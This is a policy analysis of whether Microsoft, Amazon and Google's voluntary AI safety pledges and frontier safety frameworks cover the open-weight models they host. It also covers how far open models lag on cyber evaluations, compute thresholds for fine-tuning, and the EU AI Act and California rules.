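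The average lag was four months, or six when Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher than the older leader. The average score gap on any given day was 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11.

The choice between four and six months resembles the choice between the two pledges. Epoch's looser rule, which gives four months, requires a model to plausibly match an earlier leader, while the stricter one, which gives six, requires it to exceed that leader, as the White House text does. The choice of rule also explains an apparent mismatch in the figures. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, four months of progress would add just under 5 points rather than 8, while six months would add 7, which is much closer.

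The gap has not been closing by this measure. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2023 at three months, or about 7 points.

The true lag may be longer. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared the two kinds of benchmark and concluded that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it used only the data its writers could find with moderate effort. Closed developers also keep some of their strongest models unreleased, so Epoch can't score them.

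The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in cyber capabilities directly. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two candidates for strongest open-weight model on cyber when they came out. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 tasks, which ranged from novice to expert difficulty and covered skills such as finding software flaws and breaking into websites. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

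AISI also tested the models on longer simulated attacks. One had 32 steps across a company network of about twenty machines, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in its tests of models from 2025. It treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The simulated networks also had no defenders.

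Other measurements agree fairly well. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on cyber, and similar in general capability to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models' lag on cyber at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

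AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. A model four months behind on hacking could be further behind in biology, or not behind at all. AISI also doesn't claim the lag will stay the same. Two closed models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made unusually large advances in cyber, and the results don't show whether or when open models will match them.

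If the threshold moves with the single best model, a host can defend leaving open-weight models out of its pledge. If it moves with a leading group of models, the open-weight models' lag of four to seven months doesn't settle whether they are covered until someone specifies how many months behind the best model a member of that group can be.

### Whether a general score is the right measure

A general index suits the wording of both tests, since the White House text covers models that are "overall more powerful" and the Seoul text covers general-purpose models. But the pledges are largely about particular dangers. The White House red-teaming commitment lists biological, chemical and cyber risks, among others, and the Seoul safety frameworks are to focus on severe risks.

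A model's general capability score doesn't show whether it is dangerous. Epoch AI itself says that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field. A model trained mainly for biology could therefore fail both capability tests while posing the kind of risk the pledges describe. Fist observed in 2023 that the White House commitments did not seem to cover such narrow systems, and he thought it nearly impossible to get promises from everyone able to build them. In the same commentary, his colleague Caleb Withers described a drug-discovery tool that researchers had inverted to find thousands of potential chemical weapons.

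Epoch's index for cyber capabilities, which includes many tests that its general index leaves out, would be a better guide to cyber risk. A host could use a similar index for each severe risk and treat a model as frontier if it came near the top of any of them. This would serve the purpose of the pledges better, but it requires a very loose reading of the word "overall" in the White House text. It fits the Seoul wording a little better, at least for general-purpose models.

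Even a cyber index has the same weakness if the test is relative. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users in a released version. The model produced one-click exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models at the time, so it would fail a strict relative test of cyber capability despite producing these attacks.

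The Seoul text's thresholds for intolerable risk can be absolute, such as a level of help with building a weapon. But all its references to models and systems mean frontier ones only, so a company first asks whether a model is among the most advanced, and only then whether it is too dangerous. A model that is not among the most advanced could therefore exceed a threshold without being assessed against it.

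### How a model drops out of scope

If the threshold rises as the best models improve, a model can fall out of scope without any change to its weights. Kimi K2 Thinking, which all three clouds offer as a managed endpoint, scored 145.6 when it came out in November 2025, 4.6 points behind the leader, GPT-5 Pro. Five weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro and the gap grew to 8.6 points. DeepSeek-R1 was 3 points behind the leader at its release in January 2025 and more than 19 behind by the end of April 2026, but a malicious user could still do everything with it that they could at its release.

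One argument for leaving older models out of scope is that defenders benefit from the stronger closed models and can prepare before open-weight models catch up. AISI describes this lag as a window in which to act before similar cyber capabilities become available without the same safeguards. An attack that was new when the leading model first managed it may later fail because owners have repaired their systems.

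But this assumes that defenders use the time. Software is probably the most favourable case, because people can patch a program in days, whereas protection against a new pathogen could take far longer. AISI also calls the risk of misuse from released weights persistent. People were already removing safeguards before the pledges. Paul Scharre of CNAS noted that an uncensored version of a Llama 2 model appeared online one day after Meta's release in July 2023. Llama 2 70B scores 113.1 on Epoch's index, well below GPT-4, so the White House commitments on particular models did not cover it on either reading.

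Falling prices can also make an old capability easier to use. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack would cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. V4-Pro did not get as far on that test, but it was comparable to Opus 4.5 on the shorter tasks. Cost does not affect whether a model is in scope under either pledge.

A host could avoid the problem by treating a model that qualified at its release as covered for as long as the host offers it. The Seoul text gives this reading some support because it requires risk assessment "across the AI lifecycle", which would mean little if the duty ended when another model set a new record. For the White House promises on red-teaming and public reports, the natural time to apply the test is at release. The bug bounty promise continues after release, but the text doesn't say whether a system that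 was once "within scope" stays in scope.

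## How Microsoft, Amazon and Google read their own pledges

No court or regulator interprets a voluntary pledge, so in practice each signatory decides what its pledge covers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rarely say whether theirs cover the models they host for others. But they have described their safety work in some detail, first in 2023, soon after signing at the White House, and later in their safety frameworks.

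These documents are good evidence of what the companies intend to do, but weaker evidence of what they promised. A company may filter a hosted model for commercial reasons, without thinking that a pledge requires it. A company also cannot reduce what it promised governments by describing the promise more narrowly afterwards.

### What Microsoft promised in July 2023

In *Voluntary Commitments by Microsoft to Advance Responsible AI Innovation*, dated two days before the White House announcement, Microsoft (2023) made fourteen commitments of its own. For models it trained itself, Microsoft would write a safety plan before training began, arrange independent red-teaming of any highly capable ones, and share a summary of the test results. For OpenAI's models on Azure, it would only point to OpenAI's red-teaming results, and it would rely on OpenAI's system cards, which describe a model's abilities,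 limits and risks.

Microsoft made a separate promise about testing "high-risk systems that Microsoft makes available", regardless of who trained the underlying model. The testers must be independent of the product team but can be Microsoft employees. But the promise applies at the "application level", and Microsoft's example of an application was the new Bing, a finished product. A managed endpoint for Llama is a component that customers build into their own products, so the promise probably doesn't cover it.

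OpenAI is the only outside developer whose models the paper covers. Applying the same approach to Llama would mean referring customers to Meta's test results, which helps only if Meta tests thoroughly and publishes what it finds. OpenAI, unlike DeepSeek and Moonshot, had also signed the White House commitments, so Microsoft was relying on a company that had made the same red-teaming promise.

Microsoft also argued that cloud operators should have safety duties of their own. It wanted rules for AI similar to the "know your customer" rules that require banks to verify who their customers are and watch for suspicious transactions. For sensitive uses, it said, the company dealing directly with the customer should know who is using the model, whether it is the developer, the application maker or the cloud operator. Microsoft also proposed licences for the operators of AI data centres, who would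 exchange information about threats with developers and a regulator.

This reasoning applies well to hosted open-weight models, because the host may be the only company that deals with the customer. However, Microsoft promised only to support developing such rules. It didn't promise to check customers itself, and it left open who should collect the data.

Microsoft's promise about misuse is the one in the July paper that most plainly applies to hosted models. The company promised to invest in preventing, detecting and disrupting malicious use of its "AI infrastructure, technologies, and products". A customer who uses DeepSeek on Azure to write malware is misusing Microsoft's infrastructure, whoever trained the model. But Microsoft promised only to invest, and it set no minimum level of monitoring.

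### The replies to the UK government

Before hosting an AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading AI companies for their safety policies. Six companies published replies, according to the government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

Microsoft (2023) wrote its reply partly as a progress report on the White House commitments and marked which sections related to them. In the section on evaluations and red-teaming, it described Azure AI Content Safety, a filter that detects harmful text and images. Microsoft had switched this filter on by default for the Llama 2 models it hosted, to reduce deliberate misuse and mistakes by the model.

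This is the closest any of the three companies came in 2023 to linking a hosted open-weight model with its pledge. But none of the eight White House commitments requires a content filter, so Microsoft was offering the filter as evidence of good practice, not of compliance with a specific commitment. It didn't report any red-teaming of Llama 2, and it described abuse monitoring, which looks for recurring patterns of misuse, only for the Azure OpenAI service.

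Microsoft's wording better supports the broad reading. It called itself "a developer and deployer of AI models, API services, and applications", and an API service, like a managed endpoint, lets a customer's program send requests to a model. It also counted Azure OpenAI, which ran another company's models, among "our platform systems". Microsoft wrote this seven months before the Seoul text used the words "deploy" and "systems". But the passage describes the documentation Microsoft offers to inform customers, so it doesn't show that Microsoft accepted a duty to test every model on the platform.

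Microsoft's new bug bounty programme followed the same pattern. It offered up to $15,000 for reports of flaws, starting with the AI features of Bing. Those features ran on Microsoft's and OpenAI's technology, including GPT-4, so the programme covered a Microsoft product that contained another developer's model. Microsoft didn't list the models that customers could use directly on Azure.

Amazon's reply distinguishes more clearly between its own models and those of other developers. Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists Llama 2 among the models on Bedrock, along with models from Anthropic, AI21 Labs, Cohere and Stability AI. But when the government asked how Amazon decided whether an increasingly capable model was safe to deploy, Amazon answered only for Titan, its own model family at the time. It used threat modelling, red-teaming and an analysis of likely uses to assess whether Titan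 made harm by a malicious person more likely or more severe than internet access alone would. It concluded that Titan added no safety risk. Its descriptions of bias testing and planned documentation were also about Titan.

Amazon described its usage controls for Bedrock as a whole. Automated classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, checked requests and answers for harmful content without human review. Amazon said it might share anonymised totals from these classifiers with the other developers on Bedrock, which would make little sense unless the classifiers also ran on those developers' models. It could also suspend customers who repeatedly broke its rules or the developer's. Much of this wording allows Amazon to act but doesn't require it to. For example, Amazon "may" conduct automated abuse detection and "may" suspend access.

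Two other passages relate to specific White House commitments. Amazon said it would pass on reports of abuse of its cloud that affected a third party's product to that product's maker. This suggests a host can take in reports about another developer's model even if it can't fix the model. Amazon also cited the White House commitments when it said it was exploring watermarks for generated images and sound. The Titan models it listed at the time handled only language and embeddings (numerical representations of text), and the only image generator it named on Bedrock was Stability AI's Stable Diffusion. Amazon may have been thinking of its own future models, but it didn't limit the statement to them.

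Google replied through its AI research laboratory, Google DeepMind (2023). The reply describes ethics reviews, red-teaming and tests for dangerous capabilities, all for "our models" or for Google products that use them. It mentions Vertex AI as a place where customers can find documentation for Google's foundation models and other AI tools. The sections on testing, monitoring and security describe no measures for models that other developers trained and Google hosted.

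That omission is weak evidence of how Google read its pledge, because the government had asked about Google DeepMind's approach, and Google Cloud, which runs Vertex AI, is a different part of the company. Google DeepMind also used "frontier" to mean a coming generation of models more capable than any then available, and it thought the models of the time were unlikely to need the methods it was preparing for that generation. On that view, no model hosted in 2023 would have been in scope.

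One of those methods, which Google DeepMind was considering for riskier models, was to track every deployment of a model and its derivatives so that it could reverse those deployments. This would be hard to apply to an open-weight model, because Google could do it only for the copies it runs itself.

Google's *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI*, an undated progress report on the White House commitments, is a little broader. It describes adversarial testing of "our models and products", and Google could reasonably count a managed Llama endpoint as one of its products. Google also said it supported testing of "internal and external models". Its examples were a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacking conference and the launch of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Neither involves Google testing a model before adding it to Vertex AI.

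### Why filters covered more models than testing did

In 2023, Microsoft and Amazon described tests for the models they trained and controls on use for a wider range of models. The narrow reading explains this, since the companies would see no duty to test what others had trained. But cost also explains it, because a host can build one filter and run it on every model in its catalogue, while a serious test for biological or cyber risks has to be repeated for each new model.

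The capability threshold is another possible explanation. Llama 2 was much less capable than GPT-4, so the White House promise to red-team new models didn't apply to it even on the broad reading. Microsoft and Amazon could have believed their pledges covered hosted models and still had no reason to test Llama 2.

Microsoft's treatment of OpenAI is better evidence for the narrow reading. OpenAI's models were at the frontier and Microsoft ran them on its own machines, yet it promised only to refer customers to OpenAI's results. Microsoft did more than it promised, though, because the joint safety board it ran with OpenAI reviewed frontier models before release. It has no comparable relationship with most developers of open-weight models. If it applies the July promise to their models without a similar board, it gives a hosted Kimi model less safety review than it gave GPT-4.

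### Amazon's safety framework

The safety frameworks that the companies published under the Seoul commitments show most directly how they understand that pledge. Amazon is the most explicit about whose models it means. In its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, which cites the Seoul commitments, it promises not to deploy "frontier AI models developed by Amazon" that exceed its risk thresholds unless it has suitable safeguards in place.

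The matching promise in the Seoul text refers to "a model or system". Amazon added "developed by Amazon" and dropped "system", the word that best supports the case for including a managed endpoint. The framework therefore excludes Llama, DeepSeek and Kimi models on Bedrock, however capable they are.

Amazon sets a threshold for each of three dangers: help with cyberattacks, the full automation of AI research, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It first tests the limits of what a model can do in each area, using automated benchmarks, expert red-teaming and studies of how much the model helps people complete a task. If the model reaches a threshold, Amazon adds safeguards and tests whether they work. Senior leaders then review the results and decide whether to launch, and Amazon publishes information about the evaluation with the model.

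Amazon could also run most of these tests on an open-weight model it hosts, but it could apply fewer of its safeguards. Amazon lists five examples of safety measures, and three of them apply during training: screening the training data, training the model to behave safely, and making it resistant to harmful fine-tuning. For another developer's finished model, Amazon could use only the other two, which are filters on requests and answers and a procedure for responding to incidents.

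*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier under the Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna et al., 2025) reports that Nova Premier, one of Amazon's own models, was safe for public release. It judges the model against what it calls Amazon's commitments at the 2025 Paris summit, the deadline for the Seoul frameworks. A customer choosing between Nova Premier and Llama on Bedrock can read Amazon's assessment of severe risks for Nova Premier, but the framework doesn't require Amazon to produce one for Llama.

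Amazon also answers a voluntary questionnaire for AI developers run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In its response, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Amazon answers questions about security and outside expertise partly by citing its safety framework and repeating passages from it. Those answers add little about hosted models because the framework covers only models that Amazon developed.

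Amazon has said it will revisit its framework at least once a year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve companies' frameworks, gives no version number for Amazon's, while Google's was already at version 3.0.

### Google's safety framework

Google's framework has gone through more versions than Amazon's or Microsoft's. The latest version listed in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* is 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. In a post it later updated, Google DeepMind (2025) said this version added "tracked capability levels" in some areas of risk. These supplement its critical capability levels, the points at which it thinks a model could cause severe harm without further protections.

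The overview of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers to severe risks from "frontier AI models" without specifying who trained them. On its website, Google DeepMind describes the framework as protocols for "our most advanced AI models" and says that "our frontier models" undergo rigorous evaluations. The word "our" favours the narrow reading, as "their models" does in the Seoul text. But a possessive in a summary is much weaker evidence than Amazon's explicit limit to models it developed.

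The dates also make Google's framework a less reliable guide to how it reads its pledge. Google published version 1.0 on 17 May 2024, four days before the companies signed the pledge in Seoul, so it can't have written the original scope as an interpretation of the pledge. It has had three chances to change the scope since, though.

### Microsoft's safety framework

Microsoft traces its framework to the Seoul commitments. In the February 2026 version, Microsoft says the framework "governs first party frontier model development at Microsoft". First-party models are those a company trains itself, so this wording would exclude every open-weight model that Azure hosts for another developer.

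The statement appears only in an appendix, in the entries on loss of control and harmful manipulation, two risks that Microsoft was still working out how to measure. The main text uses looser phrases, such as "Microsoft's most advanced AI models". It also contains a rule for third-party models that Microsoft trains further, so "first party" can't be a complete description. Still, only the appendix sums up the framework's scope in a phrase, and nothing in the main text requires Microsoft to assess a third-party model merely because Azure hosts it.

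Microsoft also has a broader governance programme, which it says applies to all AI models and systems "developed and deployed by Microsoft". This could mean everything Microsoft develops or deploys, including hosted models, or only what it both develops and deploys. Elsewhere in the framework, Microsoft refers to models "being developed, used, and deployed" by the company, which suggests it sees these as separate activities. But it then adds that all models "developed by Microsoft" are subject to the broader programme and doesn't mention deployed ones.

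Even on the wider interpretation, Microsoft promises less under the programme than under the framework. Under the programme, Microsoft says it evaluates models and systems as relevant and brings the overall risk to "an appropriate level". The framework sets out specific tests and risk levels, and it commits Microsoft to pausing deployment if it can't reduce a risk enough. A hosted model covered only by the programme gets none of these guarantees.

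Under the framework, Microsoft first screens a model with a "leading indicator assessment", which uses difficult benchmarks to measure general abilities such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. If the model shows frontier capabilities, testers assess it more deeply, trying to draw out everything it can do in areas such as weapons and cyberattacks. They rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft can deploy a model rated low or medium, but it has to reduce a high or critical risk first. Senior executives make the final decision.

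Microsoft has changed its rules on which models enter this process. Under the first version, from February 2025, it screened any model that its teams were optimising for frontier capabilities, any that it "otherwise expects may have frontier capabilities", and any whose initial training used more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). Taken literally, the last two rules could cover a model that Microsoft only hosted, but in practice they would have covered few open-weight models. Microsoft defined frontier capabilities as a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one general ability, or performance beyond the frontier in most of them, and the best open-weight models were months behind the frontier.

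The 2026 version replaces these rules with one based on law. Microsoft now screens "any model" that is subject to frontier-model requirements under laws such as the EU's AI Act. Read literally, this could include a hosted model whose developer has duties under such a law, even if the host has none. Microsoft probably did not mean this, since it summarizes the framework as governing first-party development. In the change log, Microsoft explains only that it was aligning the framework's scope with regulation.

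### When Microsoft's own training brings a model into scope

The only rule that expressly mentions third-party models applies when Microsoft fine-tunes them, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples, usually to improve them at some task or change how they behave. The rule sets a threshold of a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If Microsoft doesn't know that amount, it uses a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

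DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, shows how high this threshold is. A common rule of thumb puts the computing power for training at six operations for each active parameter and each token of text. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for any given token, which in V3 is only a small part of the total. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which gives:

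6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

A third of that is about 1.1 × 10^24. Fine-tuning V3 takes roughly 2.2 × 10^11 operations per token by the same rule, so Microsoft would need to train it on about 4.9 trillion more tokens to reach the threshold. The table compares smaller amounts of fine-tuning with this threshold and with the default Microsoft uses when it doesn't know the original figure.

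| Tokens used to fine-tune V3 | Operations | Share of V3's own threshold (1.1 × 10^24) | Share of the default threshold (3.3 × 10^24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.2 × 10^19 | 0.002% | 0.0007% |
| 1 billion | 2.2 × 10^20 | 0.02% | 0.007% |
| 100 billion | 2.2 × 10^22 | 2% | 0.7% |
| 1 trillion | 2.2 × 10^23 | 20% | 7% |
| 4.9 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 | 100% | 33% |

A billion tokens, roughly the text of 7,500 long books, would be a large fine-tuning project for most purposes, but it is only about one five-thousandth of V3's threshold. Techniques that adjust only a small share of the parameters use even less computing power. Microsoft has released an altered version of DeepSeek-R1, but this rule would apply to it only if Microsoft had trained it on trillions of tokens or used a similar amount of computing power on some other kind of training.

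The default threshold is almost exactly the amount of computing power used to train V3. If Microsoft treated V3's figure as unknown, it could use nearly as much computing power for fine-tuning as DeepSeek used for the original training without having to screen the result. The framework doesn't specify whether an estimate like the one above counts as knowing the figure. For a much larger model, the default is the stricter rule. If a developer had used 3 × 10^25 operations without disclosing it, fine-tuning would cross the default threshold at about 11 per cent of the original computing power, rather than a third.

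The estimate is less certain for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from their scores. Generating the answers takes computing power that the six-operations rule leaves out. Microsoft doesn't explain how it would count this.

A threshold based on computing power makes sense for finding models that may have gained new abilities, because large gains have usually required a lot of training. But it often misses models that have lost their safeguards, because a short round of fine-tuning can remove them. A model altered this way would stay far below Microsoft's threshold, even though it might help with requests that the original refused.

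The rule also covers only fine-tuning that Microsoft does, so if a customer fine-tunes DeepSeek on Azure, even with a huge amount of computing power, the rule doesn't require Microsoft to screen the result.

### Open-weight models as the baseline

Open-weight models also affect how dangerous a company's own models appear under the frameworks. Microsoft and Amazon measure several risks by uplift, the additional help a model gives someone compared with what is already available. Microsoft includes open-weight models in what is already available. Amazon includes "other publicly available research or tools" and gives internet search as the example. It doesn't name open-weight models, but a model that anyone can download is a publicly available tool in the ordinary sense.

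An uplift study, as Amazon describes it, compares people who have access to a model with people who don't. Suppose 10 per cent of participants can complete a dangerous task with internet search alone, 25 per cent with an existing open-weight model, and 28 per cent with the new model. The new model's uplift is 18 percentage points over internet search but only 3 over the open-weight model. A company that used the open-weight baseline could conclude that its new model added little, although nearly three times as many people succeeded with it as with internet search alone.

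In 2023, Amazon compared Titan with a baseline of internet access alone. The wording of its framework lets that baseline rise as better tools become public. Every strong open-weight release can therefore make it easier for Amazon's next model to stay below a threshold, even if that model is more capable than the last one.

The marginal-risk argument for hosting public models also supports comparing a company's own models with the tools already available when they are released. But using only this baseline can hide a large cumulative increase in risk. If ten successive models each add a little to what was already available, each may fall short of material uplift, even though the tenth is far more dangerous than anything that existed before the first.

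Measured against this baseline, a hosted copy of a public model provides almost no uplift. If Amazon applied its framework to Kimi K3, it could avoid this problem by comparing K3 with the tools that existed before Moonshot released it. That would show how much K3 changed what attackers could do, which is closer to what Amazon's thresholds are meant to measure for its own new models.

To judge the uplift of a new first-party model over DeepSeek or GLM, Microsoft needs reliable evidence of how much those models help with weapons or cyberattacks, from its own tests or someone else's. It could use the same evidence to decide how to host them. But the framework calls for the comparison only when Microsoft assesses an in-scope model, and it doesn't require Microsoft to publish results for the baseline models.

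Microsoft slightly weakened the role of this comparison in 2026. In the first version, the capability tests and outside factors, including uplift over open-weight models, "then inform" the decision about a model's risk level, while in the current version they "may also inform" it. The change gives Microsoft more freedom to call a model dangerous even if similar ones are already public, but makes it harder for outsiders to predict how much the comparison will count.

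Some thresholds don't mention uplift. Amazon's threshold for automated AI research is whether a model can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models. Microsoft's levels for autonomy depend on how long and complex a task the model can complete alone. An open-weight model could meet these thresholds even if many similar models were already public, so a host would have less reason to use the baseline to dismiss the result. Microsoft and Amazon would still have to decide to run the test, which their frameworks don't require for a model they only host.

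## Whether later laws and agreements reach the host

Since the companies signed the two pledges, the European Union and several American states have begun to regulate the most capable models, and six companies signed a new agreement at the White House in September 2026. A law might bind the host of a model directly, whatever its pledge covers, and might also trigger the expiry clause in the White House commitments of 2023.

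### Whether the White House commitments have expired

The companies meant the commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force, but the White House text doesn't specify whose regulations count. The preamble suggests that American federal rules do, because it promises executive action and bipartisan legislation at home and treats work with allies separately.

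On that reading, the commitments haven't expired. The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still before Congress in late October, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The White House (2026) has proposed a national policy framework for AI, but it wasn't law as of July. In June, President Trump ordered a scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their release, but participation is voluntary for companies.

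The argument that the commitments have expired is stronger if foreign and state laws count. The EU now requires testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity for the most capable models, and these requirements overlap with several of the eight commitments. However, EU law doesn't govern what a company offers only to Americans, and it has no equivalent of the promise to use AI on problems such as cancer. The expiry clause also leaves open whether each commitment can expire separately or all eight remain in force until regulation covers most of them.

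Expiry could leave a gap for hosted models, because a regulation can cover the same issues without binding the same companies. Suppose the White House commitments cover Amazon's systems on Bedrock, and a new law then places similar duties only on the company that trains a model. Amazon's promise would end, and the new law would place no duties on Amazon for its copy of Kimi K3.

The change of president in January 2025 didn't by itself cancel the commitments. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) claims that Trump "eliminated" the Biden administration's AI policies on returning to office, but that claim doesn't mention the commitments. A president can withdraw a government policy but not a company's promise. Crowell & Moring mention the 2023 commitments as background to the new agreement, without saying whether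 they still apply. A customer who wants to rely on them now should ask the host to confirm that it still stands by them, especially since the companies said only that they intended to keep them going.

### Who counts as a provider under EU law

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do a wide range of tasks. A provider develops such a model, or has somebody develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. The duties apply even if the provider is based outside the EU.

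The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these terms. "Placing on the market" means making a model available in the EU for the first time. According to the guidelines' text as reproduced by PPC Land (2025), a company can do this through a cloud service or an API, by uploading the model to a public catalogue, or by copying it onto a customer's own infrastructure.

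This list only determines when a model reaches the market. It doesn't make the cloud companies providers, because a provider must also have developed the model or commissioned it. Amazon did neither for Kimi K3, so it wouldn't be K3's provider even if Bedrock were the first place to offer it in the EU. In most cases, the developer releases the model first anyway.

The Commission gives a supporting example in which a developer uploads a model to another company's online repository and is still the provider. The example doesn't cover managed endpoints, but the definition leads to the same result for those. Microsoft sells some models under the Azure name, but this branding alone doesn't make it their provider, because a provider must have developed or commissioned the model.

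An exception applies when a developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU, but another company builds the model into an AI system and offers that system there. The Commission then treats that company as the model's provider. A host that offered such a model to European customers could count as its provider, but only if a managed endpoint is an AI system. If it isn't, the provider might instead be the host's customer, such as a bank that builds an assistant on the endpoint. The meaning of "system" also matters for the Seoul commitments.

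The guidelines aren't legally binding, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a host has good reason to rely on them until a court disagrees.

### What EU law requires of the developer

A provider must document its model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and misuse.

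The Act's test for systemic risk is close to the Seoul definition of frontier AI. A model qualifies if its capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. But the Act specifies some things that the Seoul text leaves to the signatories. It presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and a provider that disagrees has to convince the Commission. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below this threshold. It expects the required level of capability to change over time, and it doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to exclude a model.

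DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the amount that triggers the presumption. Meta reported about 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B, well above that amount. But under these rules Meta must do the assessment, and Microsoft doesn't also have to do one because it lists the model for Azure customers.

Under the EU AI Act, developers of open-weight models can be exempt from some duties if the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model freely and the developer publishes the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. An exempt developer doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and if it is based outside the EU, it doesn't have to appoint a representative there. The Act doesn't shift those duties to the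 host. The exemption may therefore leave a European customer of Bedrock or Vertex AI with less information from the developer and nobody from the developer's side in the EU to ask.

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. But there is another gap, because providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before the duties began. These models include DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4, both released in the first half of 2025.

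### When changing a model makes the host its provider

For the Commission, a host can become a provider by significantly changing the generality, capabilities or systemic risk of another company's model. Its indicative threshold is a change that takes a third of the computing power used to train the original, a fraction that also appears in Microsoft's safety framework.

Where the original amount is unknown and can't be estimated, the Commission's rule is stricter than Microsoft's for most models. Microsoft then uses a third of 10^25 operations in every case. The Commission uses that figure only if the original model poses systemic risk, and otherwise a third of 10^23, which is a hundred times lower. For a model with as many active parameters as DeepSeek-V3, fine-tuning would reach these thresholds at roughly the following points:

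| Rule when the original figure is unknown | Threshold in operations | Fine-tuning needed |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, all models | 3.3 × 10^24 | 15 trillion tokens |
| Commission, model with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | 15 trillion tokens |
| Commission, other general-purpose models | 3.3 × 10^22 | 150 billion tokens |

Even 150 billion tokens is a lot for fine-tuning. The Commission accepts that few modifications may meet its criterion for now and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

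Like Microsoft's rule, this one can miss fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards. The guidelines call the one-third figure only "indicative", so a regulator could argue that such fine-tuning changes the systemic risk significantly, even if it took little computing power. The Commission's FAQ is less flexible, saying that companies become providers "specifically" when they exceed a third.

It can also be hard to tell who modified a model. On some managed services, the customer supplies the fine-tuning examples, while the host holds the weights and runs the training. The Commission suggests in a footnote that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the original provider or a later company modified a model. For a cloud service, that would point to the host rather than the customer, but the Commission wants each case assessed individually.

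A host that became a provider by modifying an ordinary model would have duties only for its modification and the data it used. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission would presume that the modified version did too. The host would then have to notify the Commission and take on the full duties to assess and reduce the risk.

### The EU Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of voluntary measures for providers to show that they comply with the Act. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the first 26 companies to sign, according to Kroet (2025) of Euronews, and all three were still on the European Commission's list of signatories in September 2026. xAI is the only company listed as having signed just part of the Code, the chapter on safety and security, so the three cloud companies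 have signed all of it.

The companies' signatures don't extend the Code to other developers' models, because the Code is a way for a model's provider to meet its duties, and a host that isn't the provider doesn't have those duties. Amazon's signature therefore covers Nova, and Google's covers Gemini and Gemma. Either signature would cover a hosted Llama or Kimi model only if the host had become its provider, for instance by modifying it very heavily.

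Among the developers of the open-weight models on the three clouds, Mistral has signed and Meta refused. TechInformed reported that the first list of signatories included no Chinese companies, and DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba weren't on the September 2026 list either. Developers that haven't signed must still comply with the Act if they place models on the EU market, but they have to show their compliance in another way.

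### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, comes closest to addressing hosting. The act defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Both a managed endpoint and a catalogue from which customers launch their own copies fit that definition.

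But the act places its duties on a "frontier developer", a company that has trained a frontier model or begun training one. A frontier model is one whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 operations, and the company itself must have used or intend to use that many. Hosting a model or fine-tuning it modestly doesn't by itself make a company a frontier developer.

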